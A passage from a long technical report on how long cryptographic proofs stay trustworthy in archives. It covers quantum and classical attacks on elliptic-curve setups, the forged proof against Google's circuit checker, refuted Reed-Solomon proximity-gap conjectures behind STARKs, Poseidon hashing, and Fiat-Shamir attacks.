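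Even if the ceremony's participants destroyed their shares, [1] and [τ] had to stay public because provers and inspectors need them. Babbush and colleagues call recovering τ from such values an *on-setup attack*. The attacker uses the quantum computer once and can then forge openings on a laptop, or sell τ to people who have never had access to one. Groth16 is no safer, because a forger who copies a = α and b = β from the public key, as in the Veil Cash thefts, needs c = −vγ/δ, and the ratio γ/δ is again a single discrete logarithm.

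Systems that avoid a ceremony, such as Bulletproofs, have the same problem. They use curve points hashed from public constants. A quantum computer could work out how those points are related, and anyone who learned the relation could open commitments to false values.

### The size of the machine

Google's team studied secp256k1, the 256-bit curve behind Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. That curve has no usable pairing, so pairing-based proofs rely on other curves, mainly BN254 (alt_bn128 in the paper) and BLS12-381. The team made no rigorous estimate for either, but it expects breaking BN254 to take only moderately more resources than breaking secp256k1. BLS12-381, the curve of Ethereum's KZG ceremony, needs 381 bits for each coordinate, so some registers grow by half. But the secret numbers on that curve are about 255 bits long, so the number of additions in step 2 hardly changes. The team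 still expects the first machines that can break secp256k1 to be able to break BLS12-381, perhaps after a modest enlargement.

Nearly all of the computation is in step 2. With 256-bit numbers, it takes 512 point additions, one for each bit of a and b. Google's circuits look up precomputed points for 16 bits at a time, which leaves 32 additions, and further shortcuts remove four of those. The paper counts the *Toffoli gates* in the remaining 28. These gates flip one qubit if two others are both 1, and they account for most of the running time. In the smaller of the two circuits, each point addition takes up to 2.7 million gates and its lookups take about 0.2 million more. The total is about 81 million, within the published limit of 90 million. That circuit uses fewer than 1,200 *logical qubits*, each a group of several hundred physical qubits that together correct their own errors. A faster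 circuit needs fewer than 70 million gates but up to 1,450 logical qubits.

The number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit depends on the hardware. The team assumed superconducting chips on which each qubit connects to four neighbours and about one operation in a thousand goes wrong, in line with a scaled-up version of Google's existing processors. On such chips, fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough. If the control electronics react in 10 microseconds and each gate takes 15 microseconds, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so a machine that had done that half in advance could finish in 9 or 12 minutes.

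Those shorter times matter for stealing a Bitcoin payment before the network records it. A setup secret stays in use for years, so an attacker can wait for a slower computation to finish, and a slow quantum computer is almost as much of a threat to an archive as a fast one.

### Earlier and later estimates

Babbush and colleagues compared their circuits with two earlier designs. Daniel Litinski's 2023 design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and 9 million physical qubits. Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher (2026), in *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Discrete Logarithms on Elliptic Curves*, cut the number of logical qubits to 1,098, according to Quantum Computing Report, but their circuit took more than 100 billion gates. Google's result stood out because it kept both the qubit count and the gate count low.

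Other researchers have since further reduced the computing resources needed for the attack. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) describes circuits that André Schrottenloher of the French institute Inria published openly about two months after Google's paper. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) optimized these circuits for the trapped-ion machines that their company, IonQ, builds.

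| Estimate for secp256k1 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litinski, 2023 | More than 2,200 | About 200 million | About 9 million | – |
| Chevignard and colleagues, early 2026 | 1,098 | More than 100 billion | – | – |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, smaller circuit | Under 1,200 | Under 90 million | Under 500,000 | About 23 minutes |
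| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026, faster circuit | Under 1,450 | Under 70 million | Under 500,000 | About 18 minutes |
| Schrottenloher, June 2026, faster circuit | 1,462 | About 58 million | – | – |
| Häner and colleagues, September 2026 | About 1,450 | About 40 million | 19,397 | 25.7 days |

The IonQ figure assumes an architecture that the company has proposed but not built at that size, and each run has an estimated 63% chance of success. Twenty-six days would be fast enough for an attack on a setup secret. The qubit count fell again in October, when *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) reported a point-addition circuit that uses 893 qubits, compared with 1,175 in Google's smaller circuit, and stays within Google's gate limit.

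Schrottenloher's work also gives some idea of the gate count for pairing curves. His compact circuit takes about 2.4 million gates per addition on secp256k1 and about 3.6 million for a general 256-bit prime. The secp256k1 figure is lower because that curve's prime is very close to 2²⁵⁶, which simplifies the arithmetic. BN254's prime is not close to a power of two, so the higher figure is the better guide for that curve.

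Google's design needs roughly 3,200 times as many physical qubits as IBM's 156-qubit Heron R2 processor has, and all of them must work together under error correction. One self-published experiment, *ECDLP Quantum Cryptanalysis*, used the Heron R2 to attack a 14-bit problem, and the correct key came only 535th in a list of 1,806 candidates. Pollard's rho, a classical algorithm, solves a problem of that size in about 128 steps. In *Brace for impact*, Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025) proposed a series of increasingly hard challenge curves so that outsiders can follow progress from experiments like this one to a machine like Google's.

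Forecasts of the date remain personal judgements. Succinct's *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* quotes Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, a co-author of the Google paper, who sees at least a 10% chance that a quantum computer will recover a secp256k1 key by 2032. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) gives 2029 as Google's target for its own move to quantum-resistant cryptography. An archive that set its earliest plausible break date much later than these would be taking a considerable risk.

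### A proof about a hidden circuit

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, found the main improvement about a year before the paper appeared. Researchers in the field normally publish such circuits in full, but Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that others objected to publishing these. The team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. It still wanted the cryptocurrency community to believe the numbers, because exaggerated claims about quantum computers can themselves damage confidence in a currency.

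The result closely resembles a compliance proof. The witness is the secret circuit, and the public statement contains the circuit's SHA-256 hash and limits on its size. For the smaller circuit, the limits are 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates on average and 17 million operations in total. The rule requires the circuit to add curve points correctly on 9,024 test inputs.

Google wrote a program, here called the *circuit checker*, that simulates the circuit on those inputs and counts its gates. An ordinary computer can run it because point addition is classical logic and Google used only quantum operations that are easy to simulate. The test inputs come from a hash of the circuit, as in the Fiat–Shamir transform, so Google could not tailor the circuit to them.

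The tests do not show that the circuit is right on every input. A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would pass all 9,024 tests with a probability of at most

(1 − 0.01)⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰.

Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional mistakes, and a 1% error rate in an addition reduces its chance of success by at most 1%. The proof therefore covers what the attack needs from a point addition. The resources needed for the full algorithm follow from the published formula for 28 additions. The figures for physical qubits and running time in minutes come from separate engineering calculations that the proof does not cover.

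Google used SP1, a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* made by Succinct, to turn a run of the circuit checker into a proof. Such software proves that an ordinary program ran correctly while keeping its input secret. SP1 divided the run into pieces of about four million instructions, made a hash-based proof for each, and merged these proofs into one. The merged proof was not zero-knowledge, so SP1 wrapped it in a Groth16 proof to hide the circuit.

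Because of this wrapper, a quantum computer large enough to run the attack could also forge the certificate for the attack's resource estimate. Babbush and colleagues note this irony and add that no such machine exists today.

### An accepted false proof

The first forgery came two weeks later and involved no quantum computer. In *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the security firm Trail of Bits presented a proof of a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates. Google's verification code accepted it. The firm had exploited faults in how the circuit checker read its secret input and enforced its rules, so the checker approved an invalid quantum circuit and miscounted the resources it needed.

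The cryptography worked as intended. The proof correctly showed that the circuit checker had accepted some secret input, but that acceptance did not imply that a small quantum circuit existed. In SNARK terms, false claims could satisfy the relation Google had written. The zero Toffoli count revealed the forgery, but the firm that forged the proof could have chosen any figure. If it had chosen a believable one, nobody could have distinguished the forged proof from evidence of a real advance.

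Google corrected the program, and Babbush and colleagues posted a revised paper on April 15 with a note about the repair. The scientific claims did not change. Because the team still had its circuits, it could run them through the corrected program and publish new proofs.

In an archive, a reliable date can rescue a proof made before its cryptographic assumption failed, but not one made with a faulty checker, because forgery was possible from the day the checker was released. However, the fault affects only the proofs that relied on that checker, and a corrected version can restore the evidence wherever someone has kept the witness. Correcting code does not help against a quantum computer, so everyone who uses the affected curve has to move to other cryptography.

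Requiring two proofs from different families protects against one assumption failing, but it would not have stopped this forgery if both proofs had run the same circuit checker. An archive that relies on a checker should therefore keep the checker's source code and look for faults in it. A second checker, written independently by other people, would also help.

In June, Schrottenloher's circuits came within about 1.5% of Google's qubit count and used about 10% fewer gates for the full algorithm. According to Ivezic, Gidney confirmed the match, explained that the key technique had been visible in an earlier Google paper, and concluded, "We should just publish openly." The secrecy had lasted 63 days. Anyone can now test a circuit of roughly the claimed size directly, so the estimate no longer depends on Groth16 or on Google's program. Few companies could settle doubts about a compliance proof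 this way, because they usually need to keep the underlying records private.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and attacks on ordinary computers

A faster algorithm for ordinary computers could also break these curves, and in late 2026 this possibility drew more attention than it had for many years. The immediate cause was a result about *3-SAT*, the logic puzzle of deciding whether a list of conditions, each involving at most three yes-or-no variables, can all be satisfied at once. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was the conjecture that the hardest cases with n variables take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than 0.

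OpenAI published a refutation on October 26, and Anthropic published its own about six hours later. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, for every ε > 0, however small, there is an algorithm whose running time is at most

C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn),

where m is the number of conditions. The factors C_ε and c_ε do not depend on the puzzle, but they may become enormous as ε shrinks. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and the question whether P equals NP remains open. In November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass gave a self-contained proof in 18 pages, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

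The refutation does not break elliptic curves by itself. An attacker could write a discrete-logarithm problem as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would need a variable for nearly every intermediate bit of the curve arithmetic. With n at ten million variables, 2^(εn) would be smaller than the 2¹²⁸ steps of Pollard's rho only if ε were below about 0.00001, even ignoring the other factors in the running time.

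Cryptographers instead took the counting methods inside the two refutations and applied them to curves directly. In late October Akshima, Eike Kiltz and others at Bochum posted a randomized algorithm for curves over prime fields of b bits. Its expected running time is

2^(O(b/(log b)^(1/4))),

according to kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz. The algorithm is *subexponential*, because the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of b. For general curves over prime fields, all earlier methods had taken exponential time. A preprint by Kaarelson reached a similar result from Anthropic's method. On November 24 Shuchang Liu, Bingsheng Zhang and Kui Ren of Zhejiang University posted a version that uses no randomness, as paper 2026/3020 in the ePrint archive of cryptography research. It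 assumes a construction from OpenAI's proof.

The algorithm's exponent improves on that of Pollard's rho very slowly as b grows. Suppose the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2. For b = 256, log b is 8 and its fourth root is about 1.68, so the algorithm would take about 2¹⁵² steps, more than Pollard's rho. The two methods would take the same number of steps, 2³²⁷⁶⁸, at b = 65,536. Even on a million-bit curve, the exponent would drop only from 0.5b to about 0.47b. The algorithm would beat Pollard's rho at 256 bits if the constant were below about 0.84, so its practical effect depends on the constant, which neither preprint works out.

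Satoru Kanno (2026), of the Japanese company GMO Connect, applied the steps in the Zhejiang paper to P-256, a standard 256-bit curve. He found that a single stage, which tries combinations exhaustively, takes far more work than solving the whole problem with Pollard's rho. He sees no reason in the paper to lower the usual estimate of 128 bits of security, though he does not rule out that other ways of counting could be faster. His analysis suggests that the algorithms, as published, matter for curves far larger than any in use. They still weaken the argument that elliptic curves are safe because decades of work had produced no subexponential attack.

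Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, describes a rumour from late 2026 about a much more practical attack, a new classical algorithm that would cut the security of an N-bit curve from N/2 bits to N/3. Nobody has published such an algorithm, but official warnings in early December made the rumour more plausible. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, takes their wording to mean that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds that the wording does not settle the matter.

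If the rumour is true, a 256-bit curve has about 85 bits of security. Cook estimates that the energy for one attack would cost around $100 million, with a plausible range from $10 million to $1 billion. BN254 would have about the same security. BLS12-381 would have roughly 127 bits if the work an attack takes grows with the 381-bit field, but only 85 if it grows with the 255-bit secrets.

Drake, whom Cook also quotes, has told people who hold less than $10 million in cryptocurrency that they need not act yet, presumably because an attack on one wallet would cost more than it yielded. That reasoning does not apply to a trusted setup, because one attack would expose every proof made under the same parameters, and the attacker could spread the cost over all of them. An archive also gets less warning of a classical attack than of a quantum one, which requires building a large new machine. The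 table at ecdlp.live, which covers curves from 36 bits up to those in daily use, is meant to warn of a better algorithm, but it will not do so if whoever finds one keeps it secret.

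## The disproved coding conjectures behind hash-based proofs

A hash-based proof uses no elliptic curve, so neither Shor's algorithm nor a faster classical method for discrete logarithms would break it. The best-known kind is the *STARK* (scalable transparent argument of knowledge), where "transparent" means the setup involves no secret. STARKs depend on a hash function and on facts about error-correcting codes. For years, many developers relied on an unproved conjecture about those codes to choose their security settings, because settings with proven security made proofs about twice as large. Jeronimo, Liu and Rajpal (2026) report in *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed-Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* that three groups independently refuted a strong form of the conjecture in late 2025.

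### From a computation to a table

A STARK starts from the *trace*, a record of the computation's state after each step. In the quota example, one column of the trace holds the running total of restricted examples. Suppose the totals after four examples are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. The company assigns these totals to the points 1, 4, 16 and 13, each of which is four times the one before. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 4 takes those values there:

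P(x) = 1 + 5x + 8x² + 3x³.

The company then works out P at all 16 nonzero numbers modulo 17. The resulting table is a codeword of a *Reed–Solomon code*, the kind of code that lets a CD player read a scratched disc. Four numbers have become 16, so the code has *rate* 4/16, or 1/4. The extra entries spread any change across the whole table. Two different polynomials of degree below 4 agree at three points at most, so a company that alters a single total ends up with a codeword that differs in at least 13 of the 16 places. (Real systems use points outside the trace and add random terms, so that opening a few entries reveals nothing about the record.)

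The total in the next row is P(4x), and each example may add only 0 or 1, so the difference D(x) = P(4x) − P(x) must satisfy D(x)(D(x) − 1) = 0 at x = 1, 4 and 16. This holds exactly when (x − 1)(x − 4)(x − 16) divides D(x)(D(x) − 1), and the quotient then has degree below 4. The company writes the quotient's values into a second table. If any row breaks the rule, the division leaves a remainder, and no polynomial of degree below 4 can produce the values the second table would need. The inspector therefore has to check that both tables are codewords, or very nearly so, and that they match each other.

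To commit to a table, the company builds a *hash tree*, which Ralph Merkle invented in 1979. It hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte value, called the root, remains. To open an entry, it sends the entry and the neighbouring hash at each level, four hashes in the toy table. For a trace of a million rows at rate 1/4, the table has about 2²² entries, and each opening requires sending 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

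### The FRI test

The *FRI* protocol keeps the proof short by shrinking the table in rounds and spot-checking that it was shrunk correctly, rather than reading the whole table. Any polynomial splits into even and odd powers, so P(x) = E(x²) + x·O(x²). In this example, E(y) = 1 + 8y and O(y) = 5 + 3y. Once the company has committed to its table, it receives a random number z and writes a new table for E(y) + z·O(y). The new table has half as many entries, and its polynomial has half as many coefficients.

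With z = 2, the new polynomial is 11 + 14y. A second round with the random number 3 gives 11 + 3 × 14 = 53, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 17. Every entry of the last table should be 2, so the company sends only that number.

The inspector picks a random position, say 5. Its partner is 12, which equals −5 modulo 17, and both square to 8. The company opens P(5) = 6 and P(12) = 5. Half their sum gives E(8) = 14, and their difference divided by 10 gives O(8) = 12. The second table should therefore contain 14 + 2 × 12 = 38, which is 4 modulo 17, at position 8. The company opens 4 there and 1 at the partner position, 9. The same calculation with these two numbers gives 2, the expected value.

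A *query* is one such check from the first table to the last. A company whose first table is far from every codeword has to cheat at some point while shrinking it, and each query has some chance of finding the mismatch. In a stored proof, the Fiat–Shamir hash supplies z and the query positions.

The only public parameters are the field size, the table sizes and the name of the hash function, so a forger has no equivalent of τ to steal.

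### Quantum attacks on the hash

Shor's algorithm exploits an algebraic pattern, such as the relation between [1] and [τ]. A good hash function has no such pattern, but a quantum computer can still search faster than an ordinary one. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds an input with a given 256-bit hash in about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶.

To change a committed table, a forger needs a *collision*, two inputs with the same hash. Ordinary computers find one in about 2¹²⁸ steps. In 1998 Gilles Brassard, Peter Høyer and Alain Tapp described a quantum method that takes about 2⁸⁵ steps. It also needs about 2⁸⁵ entries of memory that a quantum computer can read in superposition, and nobody can build such a memory. A 2017 variant, by a group that included André Schrottenloher, doesn't need this memory but takes about 2¹⁰² steps. A 384-bit hash would raise even the 1998 figure to 2¹²⁸.

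Grover's algorithm also helps a forger who keeps altering a commitment until the hash selects convenient query positions. If one attempt in 2¹²⁸ succeeds, the forger needs about 2⁶⁴ quantum steps, which must run one after another. Even at a microsecond each, much less than the 15 microseconds Google's team allowed for a single gate, they would take about 580,000 years. A hundred machines would cut that time only tenfold. An archive that doubts this margin will last for centuries can require twice as many queries, which raises the work back to about 2¹²⁸ steps.

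### How many queries are enough

The *distance* of a table from the code is the smallest fraction of its entries that would have to change to make it a codeword. If the distance is δ, a random query misses the fault with probability at most 1 − δ, and s independent random queries all miss it with probability at most (1 − δ)ˢ.

That formula assumes that shrinking does not bring a bad table closer to the code. Each new table has the form f + z·g, where f and g come from the old one and z is random. A cheater benefits if z happens to bring the new table closer to the code, and a *proximity gap* limits how many values of z can do this. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) defines it with a radius γ and a threshold a. If at least a values of z bring f + z·g within γ of the code, then f and g must both have been within about γ of it already, with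 their errors in the same places. For a pair that fails this condition, a random z from a field of q elements brings f + z·g within γ of the code with probability below a/q.

A security proof can give each query credit only up to the largest radius at which the gap holds. For a code of rate ρ, three radii matter:

| Radius up to which the gap holds | Value at rate 1/4 | Chance that one query misses | Queries for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ |
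|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, 1 − ρ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 64 |
| Johnson radius, 1 − √ρ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 128 |
| Unique-decoding radius, (1 − ρ)/2 | 3/8 | 5/8 | 189 |

Within the unique-decoding radius, a table has at most one codeword nearby. Up to the Johnson radius, it may have several, but the number is limited. Beyond capacity, every table has a vast number of codewords nearby, so the test is meaningless. In 2020 Ben-Sasson and four co-authors proved that the gap holds up to the Johnson radius and conjectured that it continues to capacity. Developers who relied on the conjecture could halve the number of queries. For a table of 2²² entries, the openings from the first tree alone take about 45 kilobytes with 64 queries, 90 with 128 and 133 with 189, before any savings from shared hashes.

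Many systems also make the prover solve a small hash puzzle before it learns the query positions. A b-bit puzzle reduces the error of the round it protects by a factor of 2ᵇ, according to *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps* (2026). With a 20-bit puzzle, the counts in the table fall to 54, 108 and 160.

The table leaves out a/q, which extra queries do not reduce. In the 2020 theorem, a grows with the square of the table's length n. For n = 2²² and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a/q is about 2⁻⁸⁴, even without the constants. A 2025 paper by Ben-Sasson and colleagues reduced a to the order of n for distances below the Johnson radius, which improves the figure for the proved settings to about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. The same paper also refuted the conjectured settings.

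### The November 2025 refutations

Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen posted the first of the new counterexamples, disproving a version of the conjecture in which the number of lucky values could grow only moderately as the radius approached capacity. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) then disproved the up-to-capacity conjectures behind FRI and the related protocols DEEP-FRI and WHIR.

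The trouble near capacity is that the number of nearby codewords explodes earlier than people had assumed. Peter Elias's theory of list decoding puts the limit at ρ = 1 − H_q(δ), where H_q is an entropy function, and not at ρ = 1 − δ. Crites and Stewart's inequality shows how far apart these limits are:

δ < H_q(δ) ≤ δ + 1/log₂ q.

*When Lists Go Super Saiyan*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, demonstrates the effect with a code small enough for a laptop. Each codeword lists the values of a polynomial of degree below 5 at 12 points modulo 13. The experiment takes a random codeword, corrupts six entries and searches for every codeword that differs from the result in at most six places. Simple counting predicts a sharp rise in the number of codewords only from seven errors, which leave five entries, because some polynomial of degree below 5 fits any five values. Yet in each of 20 trials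 with six errors, the search found between 42 and 55 codewords.

A long list helps a cheater because the table no longer stands for one record. The company can commit to a table near fifty codewords, wait for the random challenge, and continue with whichever codeword suits it. This could make it up to fifty times as likely to pass a later check.

For large fields, the correction to the limit is small. With q = 2¹²⁸, 1/log₂ q is 1/128, so at rate 1/4 the limit falls from 0.75 to about 0.742, and the query count rises from 64 to 66. This fits Mohnblatt's estimate in the zkSecurity explainer *Proximity Gaps* (2025) that moving to the nearest unrefuted settings increases proof size and checking time by up to 2–3%. Crites and Stewart proposed revised conjectures that apply only up to Elias's limit.

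The result of Ben-Sasson and colleagues applies further from capacity. For every fixed power of n, they found Reed–Solomon codes for which the number of lucky values reaches roughly that power at some radius well below capacity. In one family, with rate 1/16, the threshold a must jump from the order of n to almost n² as the radius passes the Johnson radius of 3/4. Therefore, no single exponent works for all codes up to capacity, although the conjecture required one.

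They also describe attacks on STARKs for some simple sets of constraints, including a toy problem associated with StarkWare's ethSTARK system. These attacks show that an existing bound on the error of such STARKs cannot be improved much. They lower the security that a developer may assume for a given number of queries, but forging a proof of a real training run would still take an enormous number of attempts.

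Crites and Stewart found that good proximity gaps imply good list decoding, as did Ben-Sasson and colleagues. This made the remaining question look very hard, because in almost thirty years nobody had found a way to list-decode ordinary Reed–Solomon codes beyond the Johnson radius.

### The 2026 results

The next counterexample concerned the codes that STARKs commonly use, whose points form a multiplicative group modulo a prime, like the 16 points of the toy table. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026) showed in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* that at a distance η below capacity, where η is of order 1/log n, there can be at least 2^(c/η) lucky values, for some constant c that depends on the rate. Halving η in that range squares the bound.

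Other researchers looked for codes that do reach capacity. A *folded* Reed–Solomon code bundles several consecutive values into one entry, so an error in any of them spoils the whole entry. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) proved that folded codes have proximity gaps approaching capacity, as do ordinary codes whose points are chosen at random. Jeronimo and colleagues reached a similar result for folded codes. New systems could use such codes, but this would not help proofs already made with ordinary ones.

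Progress on ordinary codes came in small steps at first. Jo (2026), in *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius*, got past the Johnson radius by a fixed number of errors. In August the Ethereum Foundation and two partners opened better.codes, a public contest to raise the proved security of one particular code. Contestants use AI agents, and the proof checker Lean tests every entry. For a code of length 262,144 and rate 1/2, a user called nasqret submitted a proof that bounded the number of nearby codewords up to 76,790 errors, slightly past the code's Johnson radius of about 76,780.

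Those ten extra errors led to a general method. In *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed–Solomon Codes up to Capacity*, Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues credit the submission as their starting point and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with help on the rest. The classical decoder looks for a polynomial Q(x, y) that becomes zero when y is replaced by the polynomial of any nearby codeword. The new decoder adds variables to Q for that polynomial's derivatives. It is not given the derivatives, but a Taylor expansion relates them to the values it is given, which gives Q enough freedom to exist beyond the Johnson radius. Their September paper covered low-rate codes over prime fields.

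Within weeks, Jeronimo (2026), in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, extended the method to all rates and to proximity gaps. For any fixed distance γ below capacity, any sufficiently long code over a prime field, and any choice of points, the chance of a lucky z is at most

n^C / q,

where C depends on γ and not on n or q. The positive and negative results are compatible. The counterexamples of Krachun and colleagues sit in a window that narrows towards capacity as n grows, whereas Jeronimo fixes γ first and then lets n grow. As γ shrinks, nothing in the theorem stops C from growing without limit.

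*Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) rewrites both proofs in a form that is easier to check and describes the two problems as resolved with AI assistance. The theorem is still of little use to developers, because Jeronimo offers no competitive value for C and no useful guarantee for a given short code. Even if C were only 10, with n = 2²², n^C would be 2²²⁰, and the field would need about 2³⁴⁸ elements to keep the error at 2⁻¹²⁸. Common systems use fields of roughly 2¹²⁸ elements or fewer for their random challenges.

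### The prize and the deployed systems

The Ethereum Foundation had offered $1 million, the Proximity Prize, for resolving these questions. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the prize's grand challenges, which concern codes of rate 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, with a target error such as 2⁻¹²⁸. Jeronimo's theorem certifies radii just short of capacity for all four rates when the field is large enough, but Jeronimo says it does not determine the largest safe radius. The prize therefore appears to remain open, although the broad question behind it has an answer for fields of large characteristic.

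Developers could respond to the refutations either by moving just outside the refuted region, with an overhead of 2–3%, or by returning to settings proven secure, which by Mohnblatt's estimate doubles proof size and verification time. Proving time hardly changes in either case, because most of that work depends on the rate of the code, not on the number of queries.

The Ethereum Foundation chose proved security as its goal. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* reports that the foundation wants teams building proof systems for Ethereum to reach 128 bits of provable security by the end of 2026, with proofs of at most 300 kilobytes and a formal argument that their way of nesting proofs inside one another is sound. Until then, the foundation accepts 100 bits.

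Deployed systems have changed more slowly than the targets. The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026), which announces better.codes, reports that nearly all hash-based SNARKs in production rely on proximity gaps. It adds that deployed systems aim for 128 bits of security and reach that level only if the conjectures hold. The foundation wrote this nine months after the refutations. Ben-Sasson and colleagues list about a dozen systems that use FRI or plan to, including SP1, which Google used for its proof about the hidden circuit.

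### What happens to proofs already in storage

A developer can raise the number of queries in a later release, but nobody can add queries to a stored proof. Opening more positions would require the original tables, which companies usually discard because they are far larger than the proof. Even with the tables, the old file would remain as weak as before, and a forger could submit a file in the old format.

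The maker of a proof at rate 1/4 with 64 queries and no puzzle would have advertised 128 bits of security. If only query error is counted, its proved security is 64 bits at the Johnson radius and about 43 bits at the unique-decoding radius. Mathematicians have not ruled out attacks that need only that much work, though such attacks may not exist. Bitcoin's miners computed roughly 2⁷⁰ hashes per second in late 2025, so an attack that took 2⁶⁴ attempts would be a realistic danger, even though each forgery attempt needs more than one hash.

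The proved security of an old STARK can rise while the file stays the same, unlike the security of a curve. If someone proved a version of Jeronimo's theorem with a small exponent, a proof from 2024 with a large enough field would regain most of its advertised strength. An archive should therefore record the rate, the number of queries, the field, the puzzle size and the hash function alongside each proof, so that a later reader can recalculate its security from the theorems known by then. A company that has kept only an outer Groth16 wrapper may have lost this information about the inner proof.

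An archive has little reason to save space by using fewer queries in new proofs. Using 64 queries was attractive for blockchains, where every published byte costs money. In the example above, going from 64 queries to 189 adds about 88 kilobytes to the openings from the first tree, or only about 88 gigabytes across a million proofs. In return, the archive gets settings that do not depend on any conjecture about distant codewords.

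### Hash functions designed for proofs

The coding theorems assume that the hash function works as intended. Many systems use Poseidon, which Lorenzo Grassi, Dmitry Khovratovich and others introduced in 2019, instead of the older standards SHA-2 and SHA-3 because it makes nested proofs faster to produce. When one proof shows that another passed its check, the checking program has to recompute the inner proof's hash trees, and each operation adds to the proving time.

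SHA-256 shuffles and combines individual bits, which is fast on a processor but slow in a proof, where every operation has to become arithmetic on large numbers. Hashing one block this way takes more than 20,000 multiplications. Poseidon works directly on large numbers. A common version holds three numbers and repeats a short round that adds constants, raises one or all of the numbers to the fifth power, and mixes them. Eight rounds raise all three numbers and 57 raise only one, which makes 81 fifth powers. Each takes three multiplications, for a total of 243.

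The same simplicity helps attackers, who can write the whole function as a system of polynomial equations and try to solve it with computer algebra. This approach makes little progress against SHA-256. Poseidon's designers chose the number of rounds to make such equations infeasible to solve, but the methods for solving them are still improving. In 2025 researchers claimed several bounties for breaking versions of Poseidon with fewer rounds. In January 2026 the Ethereum Foundation announced a further $1 million Poseidon Prize (Inabinet, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation Charts Post-Quantum Future, Announces $1M Prize*).

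SHA-2 dates from 2001, and SHA-3 became a standard in 2015 after a public competition. By 2024 the best practical collisions for SHA-256 reached 31 of its 64 steps. Two decades of failed attacks are better evidence of security than seven years of attacks that have made some progress, although the failures of MD5 and SHA-1 show that a long record doesn't guarantee security.

An archive gains nothing by requiring SHA-2 only in the outermost proof. If the inner proofs use Poseidon and someone learns to find collisions in it, a forger can make a false inner proof, and the outer proof will correctly show that the false one passed its check. The fingerprints of the data and the model have the same weakness if the company computed them with Poseidon. The safest rule for long storage is to use SHA-2 or SHA-3 in every layer, and the extra computation may be acceptable for a file made once and kept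 for centuries.

### Proving false statements with a sound hash

Even with a flawless hash function, security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform leave a gap, because they treat the hash as a *random oracle*, an ideal source of random answers with no underlying program. A real hash function is a program, and a prover can run it inside the computation being proved. Theorists had long known of protocols that fail for this reason, but all of them were artificial.

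In January 2025 Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov published an attack on a protocol in practical use, in *How to Prove False Statements*. It concerns proofs based on *GKR*, a method for checking a computation layer by layer that Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Rothblum's brother Guy introduced in 2008. In simplified form, suppose a program outputs two numbers, y₀ and y₁, and the inspector tests the claimed output by comparing a single combination at a random r:

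y₀(1 − r) + y₁r.

The prover obtains r by hashing its commitment to the secret input together with the claimed output. Suppose the program computes the same commitment and hash to obtain r, then outputs y₀ = r and y₁ = r − 1. The company claims that the output was (0, 0), which is false because r and r − 1 cannot both be zero. But r(1 − r) + (r − 1)r = 0, so the true and claimed outputs agree at the one point the inspector checks. The prover follows the protocol honestly for the rest of the proof.

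The attack works with any hash function, including SHA-3, as long as the proof system supports programs large enough to compute that function. The forger must also have some influence over the program being proved. The paper's second result makes this condition easier to meet. For any program, the forger can write another that allows a false proof but gives the same output on every input, so ordinary testing can't tell the two apart.

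The attackers discuss one remedy, which is to choose a Fiat–Shamir hash that the programs being proved are too small or too shallow to compute. This conflicts with nested proofs, which must compute the inner proof's hash. Later in 2025, Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed a modified transform intended to resist this family of attacks. The published attack does not apply to current STARKs, but their non-interactive form also relies on the random-oracle assumption, and no theorem rules out a similar attack on them.

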